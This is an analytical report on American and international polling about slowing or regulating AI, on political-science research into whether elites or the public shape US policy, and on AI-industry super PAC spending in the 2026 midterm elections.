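A voter can hold all these views at once, and many probably do. But the halts that majorities supported applied only to the most powerful systems or lasted only until the government had written rules, so supporting them does not imply wanting to end AI development for good. In 2024 Daniel Colson, the director of the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polls on AI, said people did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted "mitigated AI development with guardrails" (Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*). The 2026 answers on superintelligence suggest that voters have since become more willing to rule out at least one kind of AI.

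### How the question changes the answer

Between half and 71% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, depending on the poll. The 71% figure comes from an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The figure of half comes from a September poll for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who lost a race for Congress after the AI industry made him a leading target.

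The poll results differ partly because the polls offer different answer options. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% in a March survey of 6,594 people on web panels, but 15% of respondents said they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, the share was 67%, close to AP-NORC's result.

In the same Blue Rose survey, optimists about the future development of AI outnumbered pessimists by 44% to 41%. In the Economist/YouGov poll on AI's effects on society, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 51% to 25%. The polls were two months apart and their samples differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, people can easily expect society to get worse even if they think the technology will improve.

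Voters are more hostile to AI over jobs than over most other topics. In a Fox News poll from April 2026, 56% of voters said AI hurt American job creation and 21% said it helped, a gap of 35 points (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). The gap was 50 points for privacy and 15 for the national economy, but only 5 for people's daily lives. A campaign against AI will do better talking about jobs and privacy than about chatbots' effects on everyday life.

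Most voters favour caution on AI even when pollsters mention competition with China. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China", 8 in 10 chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked whether competition with China justified leaving AI unregulated, and three quarters of voters were sceptical, according to a list of polls compiled by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation.

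Neither question included Trump's warning that China would take the lead. Someone who prefers a careful approach might change their mind on hearing it, or might not believe it. These polls are good evidence that voters reject China as an excuse for having no rules, but weak evidence that they would accept a halt if China kept developing AI.

Loaded wording and interested sponsors can't explain the main finding. Some polls did use wording that was almost impossible to disagree with. In May 2025, for example, 77% of adults told Axios Harris that companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" (AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025)). But AP-NORC asked a plain question, and Fox News, whose audience leans towards Trump, got much the same answer. In early 2026, 6 in 10 voters told Fox News pollsters that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

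### Outside the United States

People in most other countries like AI better than Americans do. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). In 25 countries, most of the adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. City Journal cites an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in which Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their economy worse.

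Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, describes Southeast Asians as the most optimistic about AI and Europeans and North Americans as more sceptical. Southeast Asians also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. People can therefore like AI and still want rules for it, and confidence in the rules may even be part of why Southeast Asians like it.

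This matters for an international slowdown, which would need the cooperation of governments whose voters are less alarmed. American opinion matters more for a slowdown by the leading labs, since most of them are in the United States.

### Disliking AI and using it

ChatGPT reached a billion users by June 2026 "despite backlash", Dataconomy reported. In the United States, 63% of adults had used AI by February and 23% used it regularly, but 58% trusted it little or not at all, according to YouGov (2026). In a poll reported in Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 53% of voters used AI weekly, and 81% said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

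People's use of AI is fair evidence that they want existing products, but it is weak evidence about whether they want companies to build more powerful ones. A politician who tried to switch off ChatGPT would annoy many people, including some who tell pollsters they distrust it. A halt to development, however, would leave today's models in place, and testing requirements might make them more attractive. People also use AI because their employers expect it or their competitors use it. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed, uses AI to write assignments but also wants the government to regulate it.

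Greater use of AI has not made Americans view it more favourably so far. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that use was rising while opinions were getting worse. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, and that the decline was largest among young adults. Young adults are also more likely than older adults to have used AI.

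City Journal nevertheless argues that a pro-AI majority is possible. It relies on a poll by Echelon Insights, which sorted voters into seven groups by their attitudes to 13 industries. Two groups that like AI make up 30% of the electorate, and another 12% are only slightly negative. A further 18%, mostly young, are sceptical without being deeply opposed. City Journal hopes to win over enough of them by stressing what AI can do for small businesses and ordinary workers. Together these groups make up 60% of the electorate, but a majority would depend heavily on young people, who had been turning against AI.

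### How much voters care

AI was hardly anyone's most important issue in the November 2026 midterms. In an October New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites this poll and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues even in a poll for Bores's group, which would have liked it to rank higher.

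NBC's exit poll seems to contradict all this. Gage noted in *The AI factions* (2026) that 56% of voters in the poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, took the poll to mean that data centres were a top issue for a majority.

That reading goes too far, because a voter can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors. Someone angry about electricity bills could honestly give the cost of living as their main issue and data centres as a major factor. The exit poll also named the subject for people who might not have raised it themselves. When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last with 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

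Voters can call AI a major factor without it having changed their vote, and many of the 56% would surely have voted the same way had nobody mentioned AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged the day after the election that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That is the more plausible conclusion for the country as a whole.

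But voters did care about AI. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after winning, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. In the Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime and gun policy, though still below 1%. Hashim and colleagues argue that AI feeds into larger worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills, and that a few voters who care intensely can matter in a close race. They point out that abortion and gun safety have never been among most voters' top five issues either.

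### Who voters trust

Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI before the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither. Only about half of those who identify with a party thought their own party was better equipped. An NBC News poll in March found similar distrust of both parties, and 57% of registered voters in that poll said AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times (2026)).

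Many voters also distrust the government. In the Fox News polling from early 2026, 63% of voters doubted that Washington could regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Many people who want the government to control AI must therefore doubt that it can. They may support a strict law in a poll and still see little point in voting for a candidate who promises one.

The Democrats may have gained an advantage on AI data centres. After the election, the environmental campaign group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research exit poll that gave them a 21-point lead on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power sponsored the poll and had an interest in the result, and the question was narrower than AP-NORC's. Voters might well trust the Democrats more to stop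 data centres from raising their electricity bills without trusting them to decide how fast OpenAI should train its next model.

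## When elites and the public disagree, who gets their way?

The claim that policy follows elites rather than the public rests heavily on one study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on US policy, while economic elites and business groups have a lot. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not put it that way. Their data end in 2002 and don't cover AI, but nobody has assembled a larger record of which policies Americans wanted and which they got.

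### What Gilens and Page measured

Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change, such as giving the president a line-item veto or building a fence along the whole Mexican border. He checked whether each change happened within four years. It did in 588 cases, about a third.

For each question he worked out how support varied with income. He used the estimated support at the 50th income percentile to represent average citizens, and at the 90th to represent economic elites. He also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and combined them into an index:

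alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour. O counts the opponents in the same way. Because of the logarithms, the first few groups to take a side count for more than later ones.

Gilens and Page then used regression to estimate how much the chance of a policy change rises with a group's support. Each group seemed to matter when tested separately, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. They then put all three groups in one model, which estimates the effect of each group's support while holding the others' positions constant. The coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. Knowing what average citizens wanted therefore did not help predict policy if you already knew what the affluent and interest groups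 wanted.

They estimated that a policy change had an 18% chance of happening when one in five affluent people favoured it, and a 45% chance when four in five did. The chance barely varied with how many average citizens were in favour.

The weak point in Gilens and Page's study is that average and affluent Americans want nearly the same things. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between the two groups' views was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page thought some of this came from errors that affected both groups in the same poll. They estimated those errors from similar questions asked in the same year, and correcting for them lowered the correlation to 0.78. Without the correction, the regression gave implausible results. Much of the later debate is about whether researchers can separate the influence of two groups whose views are so similar.

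### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a government faces 100 proposals, and the median citizen and the affluent agree about 90 of them. If officials do exactly what the affluent want and ignore everyone else, the median citizen still gets his way 90 times. He might think that democracy works well, but he has no influence, because policy would stay the same even if he changed his mind about every proposal.

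The figure of 90 is realistic. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined Gilens's data and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans took the same side on 89.6% of the questions.

The assumption of an obliging government is less realistic. Of every 100 proposals they counted, the two groups both favoured 55 and both opposed 35. About 22 of the 55 popular proposals went through, as did about 8 of the 35 unpopular ones. So even when the two groups agreed, they got what they wanted only a little more than half the time.

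Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, accepts that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but calls them "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". The distinction matters most when the public and influential people disagree. If the public wants AI slowed and influential people do not, their agreement on many other issues does not help the public get its way.

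### The cases where they disagreed

Branham and his colleagues looked at the 185 questions on which most affluent people disagreed with most middle-income people. The affluent won 98 times and middle-income people 87, or 53% to 47%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Bashir (2015) also found that middle-income people won 47% of the time, and compared this with a prominent commentator's plainly wrong summary of the original study, that in such conflicts "the elite almost always wins".

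But the 47% is weaker evidence of public influence than it looks. When the groups disagreed, the middle usually opposed the proposed change, and most proposals fail whoever supports them. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted a random third of all proposals, the same share it really adopted, the middle would have won about 53% of the disagreements instead of 47%.

The adoption rates, worked out from Branham and colleagues' counts, are more informative:

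| Majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and affluent | 978 | 385 | 39% |
| Affluent only | 107 | 40 | 37% |
| Middle only | 78 | 20 | 26% |
| Neither | 616 | 143 | 23% |

Support from the affluent raised a proposal's chances by about 14 percentage points, whether or not the middle supported it. Support from the middle raised them by 2 or 3. Branham and colleagues present their work as a challenge to Gilens and Page, but these results are close to what Gilens and Page claimed. However, the "middle only" row has just 78 proposals, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 35%, and the middle could still have a fair amount of influence.

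### The argument over the statistics

Bashir also challenged the regression itself by running a similar one on artificial data in which the median citizen had a substantial effect, with a coefficient of 0.41. In more than 20% of trials, the regression estimated that effect as essentially zero. If that were right, Gilens and Page's result could easily be due to chance.

Gilens had the stronger argument in this exchange. He reran the code and found that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his artificial datasets. The rest had an average estimated effect of only about 0.11, so it was unsurprising that many came out near zero. When Gilens used all the data and undid another step that had shrunk the effect, fewer than 1% of trials gave a result near zero.

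Some of Bashir's other points are valid. The model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so whether a policy changes depends mostly on factors the model leaves out. The data also count some decisions several times. At least nine of the questions are about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and the data count each one as a separate win for the affluent.

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, has made the most damaging criticism. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), he examined an earlier test by Gilens that had seemed to confirm the result. Gilens had taken the 723 proposals on which support among the affluent and the poor differed by more than 10 points. Support among the affluent predicted adoption (coefficient 0.46), but support among the poor did not (0.02).

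Enns traced this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data. He split the proposals into those the affluent liked more than the poor did and those they liked less. Within each group, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to succeed. But the proposals the affluent liked more tended to have less support among the poor, and they succeeded more often at any given level of that support. Combining the groups therefore made the opinions of the poor seem to have no effect. Once Enns allowed for the difference between the groups, the coefficients were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

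He doesn't claim that this proves equal influence. When he simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, his corrected method still overestimated the poor's influence. He thinks the groups are too alike for these data to show whom the government follows. He also found that the results of Gilens and Page's main regression depend on how much error one assumes the polls contain.

Enns therefore compared the public as a whole with interest groups, whose positions are almost uncorrelated with public opinion. Both mattered, but the coefficients on his scale, 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, are too close to show which mattered more.

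In a 2016 public reply to critics, quoted on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page called some of the criticisms sensible but repeated their main claim that less well-off Americans "have essentially no influence over what their government does". Their data cannot support a claim that strong, though the claim that all Americans have equal influence is just as unproven. Enns leaves open why proposals that the affluent prefer succeed more often. One possibility he raises is that those proposals also suit organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves.

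### What the study can say about AI

The study's "economic elites" are families at the 90th percentile of income, a different group from the elites in the argument about AI. Such a family made a little over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns points out is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. These families have no more say over a training run at OpenAI than most people do. Gilens and Page suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires have the real influence, and Page argues that such people want quite different policies from everyone else, according to the CPS Blog of the University of Michigan. Ordinary surveys reach too few of them to test this.

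The figures for interest groups are a better guide, since both sides of the dispute find that organised business affects policy. They suggest that an AI bill's chances depend a good deal on whether the industry is united against it. If five companies with strong views all oppose a bill, Gilens's interest-group index is ln(1) − ln(6), or about −1.8. If three support it and two oppose it, the index is ln(4) − ln(3), or about +0.3. This is only an illustration, because Gilens coded associations and whole industries rather than single companies. But it shows why the quarrel among the labs since September helps people who want regulation.

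The quarrel is much less useful to people who want a halt. No head of a frontier lab has asked Congress to end the development of more capable models, so the companies would all be on the same side of the index on that question.

### The advantage of doing nothing

Most proposals for change fail, including popular ones. Bashir calculated that changes favoured by at least 80% of median-income Americans happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes favoured by at least 80% of the affluent. American institutions have so many veto points that even overwhelming support gives a proposal only about an even chance of being adopted within four years.

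This bias towards the status quo has no fixed political direction. In the disagreements between 1981 and 2002 it mostly helped the middle, and 67 of the middle's 87 wins came when a proposal failed. On AI it helps the companies, because training a model is legal until a law restricts it. If the public wants a new law and influential people object, the case matches the "middle only" row, where about one proposal in four succeeded.

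A one-in-four success rate is poor for a democracy, but it covers only a single four-year period, and advocates can try again. If AI resembles the issues in Gilens's data, the public will probably lose more often than it wins in any one four-year period but still get some of what it wants over a decade. A decade is an acceptable wait for most laws, but it may be too long for a halt to AI development, because the systems people want to prevent might exist by then.

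Inaction on AI also wouldn't preserve the status quo, as it is usually assumed to do. If Congress does nothing, voters will get whatever the labs build next rather than keep the AI of 2026. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "policy drift" for cases in which the law stays the same while the world changes around it.

Once a law is in force, the bias toward the status quo favours its supporters, because a company that wants to repeal it has to get through the same veto points. An early law with modest duties can therefore be worth more to its supporters than its contents suggest, and companies have good reason to fight hardest before the first law passes.

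### The structural power of business

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would have a privileged position even without lobbyists and donors. Governments need companies to invest, because voters punish politicians when jobs disappear. But officials in a market economy can't order anyone to build a factory, so they have to offer inducements and avoid frightening investors off.

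Lindblom developed the point in *The Market as Prison* (1982). When a legislature passes a rule that raises costs, companies put off expanding, people lose work and voters blame the government. This can happen without any threats from companies, whose directors may not even be thinking about politics. Legislators who have seen it happen once will be more careful the next time.

Fred Block, a sociologist, reached a similar conclusion from a Marxist direction in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977). He thought business leaders were often too short-sighted and divided to run a government. Officials still protect business confidence, because their tax revenue and re-election depend on a healthy economy. Block expected major reforms during wars and deep depressions, when this pressure eases. In a war the state directs much of the economy itself, and in a deep depression confidence is already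 so low that officials have little left to protect.

If the theory applies to AI, resistance to a policy should be proportional to the investment it puts at risk. A halt would endanger much of the money going into data centres, along with the construction jobs and share prices that depend on it, and officials would see that danger even without lobbying. A duty to report safety incidents would threaten almost none of that money. A slowdown would fall somewhere in between, depending on whether investors saw it as a delay or as the start of a ban.

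The threat to leave also works better against some governments than others. Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that American business had the most structural power when states made economic policy, because companies could move between states, and that it lost some of that power when the federal government took over during the New Deal. States' tax breaks for data centres fit this argument well. A frontier lab would find it harder to leave the United States, because its staff, its biggest customers and most of its data centres are there, and it could not move them quickly.

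AI companies may have less of this power than their spending suggests. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week training delay, though such a short delay is a very mild test. More importantly, Lindblom's mechanism depends on voters associating investment with jobs, and most voters in Fox News's April poll said AI was hurting job creation. Politicians who worry about unemployment may come to see limits on AI as a way to prevent it, which would reverse the usual pressure to accommodate business. So far this is only a possibility, because data centres create construction work now and most of the feared job losses lie in the future.

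Block's exceptions suggest that a crash in AI shares could make officials less anxious to protect confidence in the industry, because there would be less of it to protect. The crash would also slow AI development even without government action, so a government might have its best chance to restrain the technology when the need seemed least urgent.

The theory of structural power can't fully explain politics, because companies always control investment but don't always win. In 1970, Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act and set up a federal regulator for workplace safety, although much of business objected to both. The theory explains why officials are cautious about hurting investment, but it is much less useful for predicting which bills pass.

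### When business is united

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith, a political scientist at the University of Washington, tested what happens when nearly all businesses want the same thing. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, to identify issues from 1953 to 1996 on which companies broadly agreed. If unity made business powerful, companies should have won on these issues whatever voters thought.

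Smith found that public opinion and election results counted most on the issues that unite companies across the economy, such as tax rates, pollution rules and liability for dangerous products. These issues are large and easy to argue about. Newspapers cover them, the parties take opposite sides and voters can tell how each legislator voted. A tax exemption that matters to one industry gets none of this attention, so legislators hear about it from almost no one except that industry's lobbyists.

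Smith's evidence suggests that the more completely business unites against a measure, the more likely the measure is to become a public fight in which votes matter. If so, the first two premises of the argument that AI cannot be stopped work against each other, because the argument assumes that the public will lose because elites agree.

Of all the measures under discussion, a halt would probably come closest to uniting business. Banks, retailers and hospital chains use AI and expect it to improve, so they would have reason to join the labs in opposing a halt. The fight would then be about as visible as any in Congress, though supporters of a halt might still lose. Polls show majorities for pausing or banning the most powerful systems, but few respondents had heard a well-funded campaign about the drawbacks of a halt. Smith found that business does best when it changes what the public believes,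 for instance by supporting think tanks, and the AI industry would surely try to do the same.

Smith's evidence ends in 1996, well before super PACs existed, so newer evidence is needed to tell whether the industry's election money has changed the pattern. He shows that united business needs the public on its side to win, but it often has that support, so his findings don't show that it usually loses.

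### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains how companies win when the public isn't paying attention. He studied the rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan on hostile takeovers, in which an investor buys control of a company against its managers' wishes. Managers care a great deal about these rules, while voters hardly care at all. He found that managers generally got the system they wanted under both left-wing and right-wing governments.

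Managers could shape takeover law without buying anyone's support. A politician gains few votes by mastering the subject, so most politicians deferred to the people who understood it. Informal working groups full of business representatives drafted the rules, and journalists relied on managers to explain them. All these advantages depend on low salience, meaning that voters pay the issue little attention. Culpepper contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which angered voters. Politicians then had something to gain from defying the managers, and expertise counted for less.

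AI politics has both loud and quiet parts. Hardly any voters called AI their most important issue in the 2026 midterms, which should help the companies. But most people have an opinion about AI, and reporters cover the labs' quarrels closely. It is easy to understand a data centre next door, a chatbot that talks to children or, at least as a slogan, a ban on superintelligence. It is harder to understand the amount of compute above which a safety law applies, the definition of a reportable incident or the number of days an evaluator gets with a model. Culpepper's theory predicts that the public will do well on the visible issues and that companies will do well on the rest.

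It also suggests that public attention has to last. A serious accident can draw public attention to AI for a few weeks, but writing the rules takes months or years. Legislators who want a law to survive that period could put the important numbers in the statute. If they leave the numbers to an agency, few voters will follow the decision, and the industry may have more influence over the regulators.

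Gilens's data probably overstate how often the public gets its way across all of government. Pollsters mostly ask about subjects that people have heard of, so his 1,779 questions leave out many of the low-profile contests that Culpepper found business wins. This matters less for the main questions about AI, because pollsters now ask about them often.

The American rules on executive pay show how public pressure can produce a law whose less noticed details limit its effect. After the financial crisis, Congress responded to public anger with a 2010 law that gives shareholders a vote on what executives earn. The vote is only advisory, so a board can lawfully ignore it. An AI bill with 70% support could likewise pass with a compute threshold so high that no model in training would reach it.

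## Did the AI industry's money win the 2026 US elections?

AI companies, their executives and their investors supplied most of the $70 million or more that AI-focused super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. Almost all the candidates they backed in primaries won. But in November, the network that wanted light regulation lost all three competitive races it had chosen. The money therefore did not win the elections in any obvious sense. However, super PACs can also influence policy by frightening legislators, and election results are weak evidence of whether that works.

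### The two networks and the smaller groups

Leading the Future, the larger fundraiser, launched in August 2025. Gage lists its main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife Anna. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the group has promised to fight policies it thinks would hold back innovation, let China take the lead in AI or make AI's benefits harder to spread. In practice it wants one light federal law that overrides state laws. It has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

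Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and also has an arm for each party. Most of its known money comes from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its parent nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited spending its donations on elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) found that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single quarter. That money could have come from the nonprofit's other donors, whom it does not have to name. But a gift that covers a group's educational work frees up more of its other money for campaigns.

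The two networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. Both support some guardrails, and their main dispute is over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Even on this question, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First Action, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override the states. Neither network campaigns for a halt to AI development, and voters who wanted one had no comparable money on their side.

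Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, specialised in attacking candidates they considered friendly to the industry. Tech workers and teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance, and veterans of Democratic politics run Tomorrow Together. Gage classes both groups as populists, who think the problem is who controls AI and not the technology itself.

### $72 million or $79 million

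Transformer, a publication about AI politics, counted $72.3 million of spending by AI super PACs up to 6 November. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and groups that wanted looser ones spent $27.9 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

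Both trackers use filings with the Federal Election Commission, so the gap probably comes from what they include. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a curated set of PACs with known ties to AI. In Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions*, White admits to "judgment calls" about whom to include. Her site also covers advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election without telling people how to vote, and Transformer's method does not mention these. Figures differ even for single races. For the South Carolina Senate race, Gage found $3.2 million of Leading the Future's money in Transformer's records but $4.8 million in press reports.

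Neither total includes state elections, although *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) described large sums going into them, and Leading the Future helped to fund a PAC for a candidate for governor of Florida. The network's money has also been hard to trace. According to Sledge's analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

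Fundraising claims need the same caution. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but Tech Influence Watch's *Networks* found only $75.8 million in its super PACs' filings as of July. Some of the rest may have been pledges, or gifts to its affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to disclose its donors.

### The primaries

By the end of June, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates. CNBC counted 25 winners, two who had yet to face voters and one loser, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only one.

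Many of the winners did not need the industry's money. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on one Republican and $511,025 on another, and both avoided a run-off by winning more than 50% of the vote. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that these races were never close. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

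Winning a primary does not always put an ally in Congress either. American Mission spent $509,067 to help Laurie Buckhout win her Republican primary in North Carolina, and Leading the Future announced $600,000 for Jay Feely in Arizona. Both won their nominations, so a network that reports its record after the primaries can count them as successes, but both lost in November.

### Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in effect decides the seat. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In November 2025 Leading the Future pledged to keep him out of Congress. It later supported the final version of the act, after the governor had got legislators to weaken it, but continued to oppose Bores because he had pushed for a stronger one.

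Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Other AI super PACs spent $19 million for him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Most of that came from Public First, with estimates of its share ranging from $12 million to $15 million. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won 39% of the vote on 23 June.

Leading the Future had promised to defeat Bores, and he lost, but it is hard to say how much its money contributed. Lasher was already the favourite, and he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. More than twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him, so the larger sum did not decide the race.

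The result did little for the industry's policy goals. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, as saying it was not crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

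Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby, because it had shown how much money that lobby could raise. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed", and Public First had indeed failed to elect a champion of regulation. But both leading candidates had sponsored the same AI law, which gave legislators reason to think that regulating AI was not politically fatal.

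### November

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's candidates also lost in Montana (Aaron Flint) and North Carolina (Buckhout). In Florida's 25th District, its candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. The industry-friendly side therefore won at least one direct contest between the two networks.

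Public First's Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its Republicans mostly lost. So did the three Republican Senate candidates whom a smaller pro-industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, had supported. Sorting the candidates Gage names by party makes the pattern clear:

| Who backed them | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
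| Leading the Future | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost; Ricketts won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | Collins, Rogers and Hinson lost |

All five Democrats in the table won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost, whatever their backers wanted to do about AI. The table leaves out Leading the Future's victories in safe seats, where the party label mattered even more. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. AI may have contributed to the swing, since most voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres at least a major factor in their vote. But hardly anyone named AI as their most important issue. Public First's results show the effect of party especially clearly, because the network had the same aims throughout but did well with Democrats and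 badly with Republicans.

The same wave makes the populist groups look stronger than they probably were. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets. But Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so there were only ten politicians, nine of them Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A swing to the Democrats cannot explain his defeat, but one race is too little evidence to credit the money.

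The spending may still have had an effect. Graham might have lost by more without it, and Bores might have won if nobody had attacked him. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates in similar districts who did not. Three competitive losses are too few for that, and the networks chose their races partly by who was likely to win. The results do rule out the strongest fear, that AI companies can pick whichever members of Congress they like.

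### What Fairshake did for crypto

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Crypto companies and investors raised more than $197 million for the 2024 elections and spent at least $133 million on federal races, according to The Intercept (2024). Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few opponents. The most prominent was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When he lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

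That boast was doubtful, since Trump won Ohio by 11 points on the same day. But deterrence depends on what legislators believe caused a defeat, and they had reason to worry that they could be next. In 2025 the crypto industry had a major success when Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Trump's support for crypto and the industry's ordinary lobbying also helped, so Fairshake cannot take all the credit.

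Fairshake's published win rate, which it claimed was 91% for 2024 and 92% for 2026, also helped its reputation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to support losing candidates. Any group can get a high win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Brown won his 2026 race to return to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

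AI companies have a harder task than crypto companies had in 2024. Few voters cared about crypto, so a legislator could please the industry with little risk of losing votes, much as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. AI is unpopular, and an opponent can coin a nickname for a candidate who takes the industry's money. Crypto companies also faced no opposing network as large as Public First. In New York, an $8 million attack brought in more than $16 million for its target, so it is unlikely to frighten other legislators.

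### Does AI money still deter legislators?

Successful deterrence is often hard to observe, because a legislator who drops a bill, or never writes it, because of a super PAC doesn't usually say so. The best available evidence is therefore what politicians and the networks have said and done since June, and much of it comes from people with an interest in the answer.

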